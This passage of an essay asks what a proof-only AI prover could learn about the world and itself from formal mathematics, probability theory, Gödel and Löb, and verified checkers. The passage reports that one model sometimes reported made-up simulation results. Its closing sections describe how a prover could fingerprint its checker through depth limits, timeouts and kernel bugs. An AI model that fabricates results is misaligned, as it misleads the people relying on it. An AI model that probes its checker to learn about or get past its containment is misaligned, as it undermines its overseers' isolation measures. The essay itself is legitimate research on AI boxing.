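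Rewording a statement can also change whether a prover solves it. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, rewrote 488 competition problems in several equivalent ways, for instance by reordering terms. On one half of the collection, with eight attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 78.4% of the originals and 71.1% of randomly chosen rewrites. In a few cases it failed all 64 attempts at the original but succeeded in all 16 attempts at a rewrite. Provers that reason at length before answering were less sensitive to rewording, but still affected. These networks had evidently learned how people tend to phrase problems, along with the mathematics.

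In all three studies, the models had trained on ordinary names and a great deal of human text, and only the test problems changed. A prover trained from scratch on a renamed library might adapt completely to the random strings, but it would still learn the authors' choice of definitions.

### Stripping the text

A second remedy is to delete everything that the proof checker does not need. This removes comments, copyright notices and the division into files and folders. Li and colleagues compared ways of grouping Mathlib's contents on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The folders and the naming scheme scored 0.71 with each other, but only 0.34 with the groups that emerge from logical dependencies. People had therefore put a good deal of information into the folders and names that is not in the logic.

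One can also delete the proofs and let the prover find its own. In Mathlib, 43.9% of the links between entries come only from proofs, and 8.1% come only from statements. Deleting the proofs would remove the authors' tactics and much of the information about which lemmas they liked to reuse. The prover would also have no human proofs to learn from by imitation, as systems such as AlphaProof did.

The statements would remain, including the birthday theorem. Someone could remove the whole archive or search for suspicious constants, but the search requires judging which numbers are suspicious. It is easy to decide to remove 365 and 1981, but harder to decide about the rule for 9, which is a special case of a general theorem about digits in any base. A censor who removed only what people would recognise as human might also leave clues that no person had noticed.

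### A program that writes its own theorems

The most thorough remedy is to discard the human library and have a program generate theorems. It could start from the axioms, apply the rules of inference at random and keep whatever comes out. Let G be the program and R the random numbers it uses, with R independent of both G and the world W. The generated data D depend only on G and R, so by the data-processing inequality

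I(W; D) ≤ I(W; G) ≤ length of G in bits

A program of 10 kilobytes can therefore convey at most 80,000 bits about the world, however many theorems it prints. The true figure should be far lower, since most of the program would be rules of logic that authors in other worlds might also have written. The axioms, the programming language and the method of sampling still reflect human choices. Kumar and Garrabrant likewise expect that an AI trained in an environment generated by a program is much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video.

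Almost all theorems are useless. A program that joins true statements with "and" can print theorems forever without producing one worth citing. Aksenov and colleagues argue that human mathematics is a tiny part of all valid deductions, distinguished by how well it compresses. They model this with two kinds of strings. If the order of the symbols does not matter, as with tally marks, a few abbreviations shorten strings greatly. With symbols for ten and a hundred, 365 marks shrink to 14 symbols (three hundreds, six tens and five ones). If the order does matter, most strings have no pattern to exploit. Even if the number of abbreviations grows polynomially with string length, the worst strings shrink by at most a constant factor. Mathlib compresses well, as tally marks do, but a random deduction usually would not.

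They propose to steer AI systems towards theorems that compress well, such as those with a short statement and an enormous proof. They would also rank theorems by their importance in Mathlib's network, much as Google's PageRank ranks web pages by their links. The difference matters for an ignorant prover. A compression score can be a short program whose only input is the generated theorems, so it adds very little to G. A ranking based on Mathlib takes the whole human library as input, so the bound has to include that library.

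A generated library also keeps selection information from the prover only until someone requests a particular proof. If an engineer asks it to prove that a train with certain brakes stops within 450 metres, the request itself contains such information, however carefully the prover's designers generated the training data.

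## Do formal probability and statistics teach a prover to learn about a world?

The engineer who wants a proof about a train's brakes might also send test results showing that the train stopped within 450 metres in eight of ten test stops on wet rails. Mathlib already contains much of the mathematics that a statistician would use to predict the eleventh stop. A prover that had mastered this mathematics could prove a great deal about how to learn from evidence, even if it had never been given any evidence.

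This mathematics starts from Kolmogorov's axioms, not from facts about brakes or anything else. The axioms belong to measure theory, the general study of the sizes of sets, including lengths and areas. The Lean community's *Basic probability in Mathlib* describes how the library builds probability on measure theory. A random variable is a function on a set of possible outcomes, and its expected value is an integral.

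### Eight stops in ten

The rule for updating odds on clues about a library's authors is one form of Bayes' rule. Another form gives the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing evidence e:

p(h | e) = p(e | h) p(h) / p(e)

The numerator is the probability that h and e are both true, so the rule follows directly from the definition of conditional probability. It requires only that p(e) is not zero.

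For the train, let the hypotheses be the possible values of p, the chance that a stop succeeds, and assume that the stops are independent. A particular sequence of eight successes and two failures then has probability p⁸(1 − p)². Suppose also that the prior is uniform, so that it favours no value of p between 0 and 1 over any other. The probability that the next stop succeeds is the average value of p, weighted by how well each value fits the data:

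∫ p⁹(1 − p)² dp / ∫ p⁸(1 − p)² dp = (9! 2! / 12!) / (8! 2! / 11!) = 9/12 = 0.75

In general, s successes in n trials give (s + 1)/(n + 2), a formula due to Pierre-Simon Laplace.

The theorem establishes only that the answer is 0.75 given that prior, independent stops and those results. The eight successes are data, which no theorem could have supplied, and the uniform prior is a choice. A more sceptical inspector might start with the uniform prior but also count the 49 successes and 49 failures of an older train of the same type. The answer would then be (57 + 1)/(108 + 2), or about 0.53, which follows just as strictly from Bayes' rule.

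Mathlib keeps these ingredients apart. Degenne (2025), in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, describes how it uses Markov kernels, which are functions that assign a probability distribution to each input. In one of his examples, good weather today gives an 80% chance of good weather tomorrow, and bad weather gives 40%. Without its technical conditions, the definition that corresponds to Bayes' rule begins like this:

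```
def posterior (κ : Kernel Ω X) (μ : Measure Ω) : Kernel X Ω
```

Here μ is the prior over the unknown quantity, and κ gives the distribution of the data for each value of that quantity. The result is another kernel, which takes data and returns updated probabilities. Someone still has to provide the prior, the model and the data.

### Does the order of the stops matter?

The calculation assumed that the train has a fixed but unknown chance of stopping in time. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, did not believe in such chances, and in 1930 he showed how to do without them. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering any finite number of its results does not change their joint probability. *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023) states his theorem that an infinite sequence of successes and failures is exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture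 of independent coin tosses. Anyone who thinks the order is irrelevant must therefore reason as if the results came from repeatedly tossing one coin, whose bias p was drawn from some prior.

The theorem does not determine the prior or establish that the order of the stops is irrelevant. Whether the order matters depends on the train. If the two failures happened at the last two stops, the brakes may be wearing out, and 0.75 is too high.

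The sequence also has to be infinite. Suppose a bag holds one red ball and one black ball, and you draw both. The two possible orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But a mixture of coin tosses in which red and black are equally likely would give two reds at least a quarter of the time, and you can never draw two reds from this bag. For finite sequences, the theorem holds approximately if the part you look at is short compared with the whole.

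### Why should beliefs be probabilities?

De Finetti also argued that the laws of probability follow from a willingness to bet. Suppose an agent gives the next stop a 0.6 chance of succeeding and a 0.5 chance of failing, and will pay 0.6 and 0.5 for tickets that are each worth 1 if their outcome occurs. Someone can sell it both tickets for 1.1, and it will get back 1 whether the stop succeeds or fails, so it is certain to lose 0.1. *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates* (2021) proves that avoiding every sure loss of this kind is equivalent to obeying the laws of probability. The argument assumes that the agent will buy or sell any bet at its stated price.

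In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox gave an argument that doesn't use bets. He assumed that a degree of belief is a number, that belief in "not A" depends only on belief in A, and that belief in "A and B" depends only on belief in A and belief in B given A. He concluded that, under some smoothness conditions, one can always rescale such beliefs so that they obey the laws of probability. Joseph Halpern found a counterexample in 1999 with finitely many statements, so the argument also needs a rich enough set of statements.

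Leonard Savage started from choices and proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences satisfy a list of postulates acts as though it were maximising expected utility under a unique set of probabilities. One postulate, which people often violate, is that a result two options share should not affect the choice between them. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", although adding yellow to both bets should make no difference. Savage's postulates are therefore better as advice than as a description of how people choose.

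These arguments all concern how beliefs should fit together. An agent can meet their requirements if it gives the next stop a 75% chance of success, if it gives it 53%, or even if it is certain of success for no reason, provided its other beliefs are consistent with that.

### Ravens that stay black

More data can make up for a poor prior. After 800 successes in 1,000 stops, Laplace's formula gives 0.799 and the sceptical inspector's answer is 0.773. After 8,000 in 10,000, the answers are 0.800 and 0.797. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) traces results of this kind back to Laplace, and Joseph Doob proved a very general one in 1949. As *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) states it, the learner's probabilities concentrate on the true value if the data are independent draws from a distribution that depends on the unknown quantity, and different values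 of the quantity give different distributions.

The proof relies on the fact that a Bayesian learner cannot expect new evidence to push a forecast in any particular direction. After eight successes in ten, the forecast is 0.75. Another success would raise it to 10/13, and a failure would lower it to 9/13. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

0.75 × 10/13 + 0.25 × 9/13 = 0.75

The learner's forecasts are a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example. Doob proved that a martingale that stays within fixed limits eventually settles down, so the learner's forecasts must too.

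Doob's theorem, however, guarantees success only for a set of true values that has prior probability 1. An inspector who has ruled out every p above 0.5 will never discover that it is 0.8. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) considers this limitation acceptable for many models in practice, but the exceptions can be much more troublesome when the unknown is a whole curve or distribution rather than a single number. According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), these exceptions convinced many statisticians that Bayesian methods were unsuitable for such problems. Lorraine Schwartz gave a stronger condition in 1965, which requires the prior to put some probability close to the truth.

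David Blackwell and Lester Dubins compared two forecasters, P and Q. Suppose P gives probability zero to every event that Q does. If P is right, Q's forecasts of the entire future will approach P's, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the assumption about probability-zero events is essentially necessary.

An old puzzle about ravens shows that a reasonable-looking prior can give the truth no weight. With a uniform prior on the proportion of black ravens, someone who has seen 999 ravens, all black, gives the next one a 1000/1001 chance of being black. The chance that the next thousand are all black is only a half. The chance that every future raven is black is zero, however many black ravens turn up, because the uniform prior gave no weight to a proportion of exactly 1. If the observer had instead put 1% on "all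 ravens are black" and spread the other 99% evenly, the same 999 ravens would have raised that 1% to about 91%. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to show that any learner that gives the true distribution some weight will eventually get the right answer about the ravens.

### Shorter files and smaller errors

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, connected forecasting with compression. In an ideal code, recording an event to which the forecaster gave probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits. With a forecast of 0.75, a successful stop takes 0.415 bits and a failure takes 2. If 80% of stops succeed, the average is 0.732 bits per stop. Someone who knew the true rate would need 0.722, and someone with no idea, who forecast 0.5, would need 1. The difference between 0.732 and 0.722 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard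 measure of how far a forecast is from the truth. Better forecasts therefore produce smaller files, at least for long records, where rounding up to whole bits hardly matters. Language models learn by reducing this same average number of bits.

A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. It measures compression without using probabilities, and it is the idea behind Solomonoff's prior. Catt and Norrish (2021), in *On the formalisation of Kolmogorov complexity*, verified the main theorems in HOL4, a system similar to Lean. One theorem is that no program can compute this length for every string. Another is Kraft's inequality, which applies to codes in which no codeword is the start of another. It states that the sum of 2^(−l) over all codewords, where l is a codeword's length, is at most 1. For the codewords 0, 10 and 11, the sum is ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1. One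 can therefore treat 2^(−l) as the probability of a codeword of length l, and a good compressor as a forecaster.

Generalisation bounds do not need a prior. Suppose that a learner chooses among M rules after testing them all on n examples. The probability that any rule's error rate on the examples differs from its true error rate by t or more is at most

2M e^(−2nt²)

For 256 rules, 1,000 examples and a difference of 0.1, the bound is about one in a million. The examples must be independent and come from the same distribution as later cases, so a bound based on tests on wet rails doesn't apply to icy ones. The bound also doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because all 256 rules may be bad, in which case the examples will reliably show that.

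When there are infinitely many rules, theorists replace M with a measure of how flexibly the rules can fit data, such as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) constructs a set of rules with a very low VC dimension and a learner that fits every training example but does not generalise reliably. Textbooks rule out such cases with an extra technical condition on the rules.

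### What have proof checkers verified?

Most of this theory has reached formal libraries only recently. Ying and Degenne (2022), in *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib*, describe one of mathlib's first developments in probability, about 9,200 lines long. They first had to define conditional expectation, the average value of a quantity given partial information. The later work on Markov kernels took about 10,000 lines. Freer (2026), in *Three Roads to de Finetti's Theorem in Lean 4*, reports a library of more than 42,000 lines that proves the theorem in three ways. He completed it in three months with a great deal of help from Claude and GPT models.

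The central limit theorem explains why measurement errors often follow a bell curve. If you add many independent quantities with the same distribution and a finite variance, the suitably rescaled sum approaches a normal distribution. For example, if 80% of stops succeed, the number of successes in 10,000 will be within 80 of 8,000 about 95% of the time. *A formally verified proof of the Central Limit Theorem* (2014) describes a proof in Isabelle, a system like Lean, and Mathlib's page *Central limit theorem* now has one too. Another Lean library, *ProbabilityApproximation*, contains bounds on how far a finite sum can be from the bell curve.

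*Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2025) constructs a random path that is continuous and whose movement over any period has a normal distribution, with a variance equal to the length of the period. Einstein used mathematics of this kind in 1905 to predict how far molecular collisions would push a speck floating in water, and Perrin's experiments tested the prediction. For a real speck, the variance is 2Dt, where t is the time and D is a number, absent from the Lean files, that depends on the temperature, the liquid and the size of the speck.

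Formal proofs of learning theory itself appeared in 2025 and 2026. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda et al., 2025) proves a bound based on how well a set of rules can fit random noise. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) added some 30,000 lines of more advanced theory in about 500 hours of supervised work with an AI agent. They had to supply assumptions that standard textbooks leave unstated. A formal-only prover might therefore state the conditions of these theorems more accurately than most students could.

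| Topic | Proof checker | A theorem it has verified |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation and martingales | Lean | a martingale with bounded average size converges |
| Markov kernels | Lean | Bayes' rule for general probability distributions |
| Exchangeability | Lean | de Finetti's theorem for infinite sequences |
| Sums of random quantities | Isabelle, Lean | the central limit theorem |
| Brownian motion | Lean | a random path with the required properties exists |
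| Learning theory | Lean | error bounds for fitting a line to noisy data |
| Kolmogorov complexity | HOL4 | no program computes it for every string |

### The eighth combination

Even a prover that knew all of these theorems would have no guarantee of learning well in our world. Suppose that a learner watching the row of lamps has seen the results for seven of the eight combinations and must guess the eighth. For any seven results, exactly two of the 256 rules remain, and they disagree about the eighth, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. Every method therefore succeeds for exactly 128 of the 256 rules, even one that always guesses the opposite of what seems likely.

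This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert made well known in the 1990s. Every learner does equally well on cases it has not seen when the results are averaged over all possible worlds. A related type of result does not average over worlds. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) gives a Lean-checked proof that, for every learner of a certain kind of task, there is some distribution of examples on which the learner does badly.

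Nobody thinks all worlds are equally likely, since most would look like random noise, and the theorems leave open that a learner can succeed in a world with patterns. They show that a learner succeeds there because its expectations happen to suit that world. Mathematics is the same in every world, so it can't determine which expectations suit ours.

Trying to assume nothing does not help, because there is more than one way to do it. Laplace's uniform prior gives equal weight to all values of p, and the probability that the eleventh stop succeeds is then 0.75. Another uniform prior gives equal weight to all 2,048 possible sequences of eleven stops. Two of them begin with the ten results already seen, one ending in success and the other in failure, so the probability is 0.5. Under this prior, it would still be 0.5 after a million successful stops. Laplace's prior allows learning because it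 treats the stops as alike, which is already an assumption about trains.

Mathematics can, however, limit the cost of a poor prior. Suppose that a learner's forecast Q is a weighted average of the forecasts from a list of possible worlds, and that the true world P has weight w. Then Q(x) ≥ w P(x) for every sequence x, and taking logarithms gives

log₂ 1/Q(x) ≤ log₂ 1/P(x) + log₂ 1/w

By Shannon's measure, the learner therefore wastes at most log₂(1/w) bits, however much data it sees. If the true world has a weight of one in a million, the learner wastes at most 20 bits. For the lamps, the limit is 8 bits, one for each combination, so the guarantee becomes useful only after the learner has seen all eight combinations.

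A prover could work out this strategy from theorems alone and recommend a long list of worlds to be safe. But the learner has to run every world on the list, and no computer can run all programs. A list short enough to use must leave out almost all worlds, and choosing one that includes ours requires some information about it.

### Does a prover follow the rules it proves?

In an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts A and "if A, then B", but will not accept B. Achilles asks it to agree that anyone who accepts both statements must accept B. The tortoise adds this to the statements it accepts, but still will not accept B. Accepting a rule of inference as another true statement is different from using it to draw a conclusion.

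A prover could likewise help the engineer with Bayes' rule, by proving in Lean that a uniform prior and eight successes in ten trials give a 3/4 probability of success on the next trial. The update would be correct, but the request would supply the prior and the data, and the network would produce the proof by choosing tactics. Nothing in that process requires the network itself to expect success three times in four. Its own expectations are about which tactics will work. They come from trial and error during training, and it would have them even if its library contained no probability theory.

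Language models can contain a rule and still fail to apply it. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave each model the prior and the exact probabilities, then asked it to update after each result. Five models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. By the end, the probability they gave to the correct class was more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian learner. Three of these models were also allowed to reason at length first, and their answers were then almost exact. They set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining mistakes were mostly in arithmetic. Their weights were the same in both conditions, so they already contained the rule but needed to work through the steps to apply it reliably.

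In a harder version, the probabilities had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a simulation as necessary but could not run one, and it sometimes reported made-up results. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal learner. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise recommends an external interpreter for models that can state a correct algorithm but fail to carry it out.

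Models can also fail without making an arithmetic error, by not using what they have correctly worked out. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Gemma 2 27B on a choice between slot machines with unknown payouts. The standard rule scores each machine by its average payout so far, plus a bonus if the player has rarely tried it, and picks the machine with the highest score. The model's calculations identified the right machine 89% of the time, but it did not reliably choose it. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), models had to judge whether a source was lying about which of two options paid off, and separately to say which one did. When Qwen 72B correctly identified a lying source, it still usually believed the report, and picked the right option only 12% to 20% of the time.

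*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models update more consistently with the theorem, even before any training to follow instructions. A network can also learn to update this way without being given the theorem. Filbry and colleagues cite several studies in which transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned to approximate Bayesian updating after training for that purpose. This suggests that practice at predicting data matters more than learning proofs about it.

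None of these experiments involved a formal-only prover. The general-purpose models were trained on a vast amount of text in which people draw conclusions from evidence, so their successes cannot show what a model would learn from the theorems alone. A direct test would be to train two formal-only provers, one with Mathlib's probability files and one without, and compare how quickly each learns to predict a biased coin.

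## What can a prover learn about itself from the mathematics of computation and proof?

A prover is a program that searches for proofs. Mathematicians have studied both programs and proofs in detail, and Lean libraries already contain much of what they found. A formal-only prover could therefore learn theorems that apply to systems like itself, including theorems about programs that use their own text and about theories that refer to their own proofs.

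### A program that prints itself

The Python program below prints an exact copy of itself without looking at the file it came from.

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program with a gap marked `%r`. The second line puts the template into its own gap and prints the result.

In 1938 Stephen Kleene proved that a program can use its own text for any task. Let Q be a program with two inputs, a program text x and some other data y. Q might count the letters in x, for example, or search for a proof that x never stops. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program e that needs only y and does what Q would do with e and y. To build it, let diag(x) be the text of a program that runs x with x itself as the first input. Let R be the program that takes x and y and runs Q on diag(x) and y. Then e is diag(R):

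e(y) = R(R, y) = Q(diag(R), y) = Q(e, y)

Mathlib contains this theorem, so a prover could learn from it that a program can use its own complete code. It could not learn that it is such a program, and it almost certainly isn't. A programmer builds the self-description into e. Training only adjusts a network's weights until it proves theorems well, and doesn't give the network a copy of the weights it can read.

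### Proofs about proofs

Kurt Gödel had used much the same construction for proofs in 1931. His method, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, gives every symbol a number and combines these numbers into a single number for each formula and each proof. Arithmetic can describe the run of any program, including one that checks proofs, so it has a formula Prov(x) that is true exactly when some number codes a proof of formula number x. Below, T is a theory such as Peano arithmetic, and □A means "A has a proof in T".

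The next step is to build sentences that refer to themselves. By the diagonal lemma, for any property C that T can express, there is a sentence B for which T proves

B ↔ C(the number of B)

The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* is based on substitution. Let sub(n) be the number of the formula you get by putting n in place of the variable in formula number n. Let d be the number of the formula C(sub(x)), and let B be C(sub(d)). B is what you get by putting d into formula number d, so sub(d) is the number of B itself.

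Gödel's first incompleteness theorem follows from the lemma when C is "has no proof". The lemma then gives a sentence G that is equivalent to ¬□G. Suppose T proves G. Then T can also verify that proof, so it proves □G. But T also proves ¬□G, which follows from G, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove G, which means that G is true. T cannot refute G either, as long as it never proves that a computation stops when it runs forever.

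The second incompleteness theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* roughly puts it, is that a consistent system with a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Aaronson, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, applies this to a program that lists all the consequences of the axioms of set theory and stops if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but nobody can prove this from those axioms. In 2016 he and Adam Yedidia published an explicit machine with 7,918 states that behaves similarly, and others have since found much smaller ones. Lean's axioms are stronger than those of set theory and can prove that Aaronson's program never stops, but they cannot prove the same about a program that looks for contradictions in Lean.

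### Löb's theorem

Everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true, so □A → A ("if Peano arithmetic proves A, then A") is true for every sentence A. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that Peano arithmetic proves □A → A only when it already proves A. He was answering Leon Henkin's question about sentences equivalent to their own provability, and his theorem implies that all such sentences are provable.

The proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* presents it, uses three facts about T:

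- (a) If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- (b) T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- (c) T proves □A → □□A.

Now suppose that T proves □A → A. Then T also proves each of these lines:

1. B ↔ (□B → A), for some sentence B, by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(B → (□B → A)), from line 1 by (a).
3. □B → □(□B → A), from line 2 by (b).
4. □B → (□□B → □A), from line 3 by (b) again.
5. □B → □□B, by (c).
6. □B → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
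7. □B → A, from line 6 and the assumption that T proves □A → A.
8. B, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □B, from line 8 by (a).
10. A, from lines 7 and 9.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where A is a contradiction, ⊥. Then □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that T is consistent. If T proved its own consistency, it would also prove ⊥.

### The logic of provability

The logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, adds □ to ordinary propositional logic. Its axioms for □ are (b) above and □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem written as a statement inside T. It also has the rule that if A is a theorem, so is □A. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that these principles are complete. A formula is a theorem of GL exactly when Peano arithmetic proves every sentence that results from replacing its letters with sentences of arithmetic and □ with Prov.

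GL is also decidable. One can test a formula on diagrams of points joined by arrows, where □p holds at a point if p holds at every point its arrows lead to. For example, both halves of □p ∨ □¬p fail at a point with arrows to two others, one where p is true and one where it is false, so GL does not prove the formula. By Solovay's theorem, there is therefore a sentence of arithmetic that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute. GL also shows that Gödel's sentence didn't need to refer to itself. Any p that GL can prove equivalent to ¬□p is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so G amounts to the claim that T is consistent.

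A prover could use GL to answer many questions about what a system like itself can prove. But GL is equally correct for Peano arithmetic, set theory and many other theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a weakness as well as a strength, since the logic doesn't reveal differences between theories. So a reasoner could not use it to find out which theory it was working in.

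### Can a prover trust its successor?

Suppose that a train's controller acts only after proving in T that the action is safe, and that it can hand over to a faster controller that follows the same rule with the same T. Let S be the statement that the successor's next action is safe. The successor will act only if □S, so to approve the handover, the first controller has to prove □S → S. By Löb's theorem, it can do that only if it can prove S. It would therefore have to work out for itself that each of the successor's actions is safe, which removes much of the reason for having a successor.

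Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. One way to avoid it is to give the successor a weaker theory. For example, Peano arithmetic does prove □A → A if □ refers only to proofs from some fixed, finite part of its axioms. But each later successor then needs a still weaker theory. Another way is to stop requiring certainty. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noticed that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he did not show that such agents would keep their properties in their successors. The paper sketches results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

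The obstacle arises when the first controller has to trust proofs it has not seen. If the successor hands over its proof of S, the first controller can check it, as people would check a prover's proofs in guaranteed-safe AI.

### What have proof checkers verified about proof?

Natarajan Shankar had a computer check a proof of the first incompleteness theorem in 1986, and researchers have since done so in several other systems. The second theorem is harder because one has to prove facts about a formal system inside another formal system, which is defined inside the proof assistant. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, note that Russell O'Connor's earlier version took several of the necessary facts as axioms, while Lawrence Paulson's used finite sets instead of arithmetic. Their Lean proof stays within arithmetic. They avoid most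 of the nesting by reasoning about an arbitrary structure that satisfies the axioms, since anything true in all such structures has a formal proof.

They also verified Löb's theorem and Solovay's theorem. *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (2022) had already dealt with the logic GL, but without its link to arithmetic.

Some of their other theorems would be of practical interest to a prover. One concerns supexp, a function that grows extremely fast (supexp(2) is 16 and supexp(3) is 2²⁵⁶). For any number e, there is a provable sentence whose every proof has a code of at least supexp(e). If e is a billion, no real prover could write such a proof down or find one by searching. Another theorem is that adding any unprovable sentence as an axiom makes some proofs enormously shorter. A prover could conclude that it lacks the space to prove some theorems, and that a new axiom would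 let it prove some of them.

### Checkers that check themselves

A proof checker is a program, so one can prove theorems about it. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean. The checker took 59 minutes to check Mathlib and the libraries it depends on, compared with 45 minutes for the original kernel on the same computer.

Carneiro's larger aim is to prove that the checker follows Lean's rules and that the rules never lead to a contradiction. By Gödel's theorem, Lean cannot prove the second part outright, so the proof needs a stronger assumption. In 2019, Carneiro showed that an earlier version of Lean is consistent if set theory remains consistent when one adds certain extremely large sets. One lemma in that work turned out to be wrong, so two of its theorems became conjectures again, but the consistency proof still holds. In the published version,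 Carneiro proves parts of the checker correct and reports that the work exposed a soundness bug in Lean, which has since been fixed. Carneiro's 2026 talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, covers the verification of large parts of the checker.

MetaRocq is a similar project for Rocq (the two were formerly called MetaCoq and Coq). Its checker comes with a proof that it accepts everything it should, which is impossible for Lean's checker. But its soundness proof depends on Rocq's computations always ending. Lean's computations do not always end, so Lean4Lean stops after 1,000 nested calls of a certain kind, which is enough to check all of Mathlib.

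*HOL in HOL* (2026) deals with soundness, completeness and consistency for higher-order logic, with and without the axiom of infinity. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the logic with infinity cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. It can, however, prove the consistency of the logic without infinity, as John Harrison showed in 2006. To prove the consistency of the full logic, he had to add an axiom that provides still larger sets.

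### A network described in Lean

These results describe checkers and formal systems, but not the neural network that chooses a prover's tactics. Lean can describe networks too. A typical artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

In 2017 Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill used Lean to build Certigrad, a system for training neural networks. Training repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and they proved that the directions Certigrad estimates are right on average. The library TorchLean (2026) also models the rounding in 32-bit arithmetic, so its theorems can apply to the numbers a computer actually produces.

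A prover could learn from a library like this what a network is and how training changes one, but not what its own weights are. AlphaProof's 3 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, have 2 to the power 48 billion possible settings. A theorem about all networks of that design is true of every setting, so it doesn't identify the prover's own. To prove something about its own settings in particular, the prover would need a description of them, which could take up to 48 billion bits. The training program, data and random seed might form a much shorter description, but recomputing the weights from it would mean repeating the whole training run.

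### Sugar on the supermarket floor

Even a complete description would leave something out if it lacked "I" or a similar word, as the philosopher John Perry argued in 1979. He told of following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker each time he went round the counter, and eventually he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and looked in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

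The same year, David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis argued that neither god would necessarily know which of the two he is.

A prover whose library described Lean4Lean, TorchLean and its own weights would be in a similar position. It might prove that the checker accepts only proofs that follow the rules, but it could not even state "this checker is checking me" in Lean, because formal mathematics has no word for "I". Kleene's theorem doesn't provide one, because although the program e contains its own text, another program could contain the same text as data about something else.

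### What do the checker's answers reveal?

Perry worked out the truth partly because his own movements affected what he saw. A prover gets the same kind of evidence in training, because it submits proofs and receives answers that depend on them.

Each verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" carries at most one bit of information, and usually much less. A perfect reasoner that knew Lean's rules could predict a perfect checker's verdict and would learn nothing from it. Such a reasoner would learn only from verdicts that depend on which checker is running. A post in the Lean Zulip chat archive (February 2026) lists five checkers in a public comparison, including Lean4Lean and nanoda. Another participant describes nanoda as almost twice as fast as the official kernel at checking Mathlib. If all five were equally likely, identifying the one in use would take log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

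One way to tell checkers apart is by their limits. Suppose a prover submits valid proofs that need different depths of nested calls to check. If the checker's limit is between 1 and 1,024, ten well-chosen proofs are enough to find it, because each can halve the range. If the limit turns out to be 1,000, and the prover's library contains the source code of Lean4Lean, which has the same number in it, the prover has some evidence that the program in its library is the one checking its proofs, which no theorem in the library could have provided.

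A prover could use bugs to identify its checker even more precisely, because a proof that exploits one of the kernel bugs Lean's developers fixed in 2026 would pass in some versions and fail in others. Lean is also a programming language, so an environment that runs a prover's output needs to be isolated regardless of what the prover knows.

If a checker stops after ten seconds and usually completes between two and three billion steps, the prover could discover that range without knowing what a second is. If the cut-off moved from day to day, the prover could infer that something else was affecting the machine. Lean's default limit counts memory allocations instead, which largely avoids this. Error messages could reveal more, since Lean's are in English, but they are easier to control. A designer who wanted to keep the prover ignorant of the physical world could reduce each message to a single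 bit.

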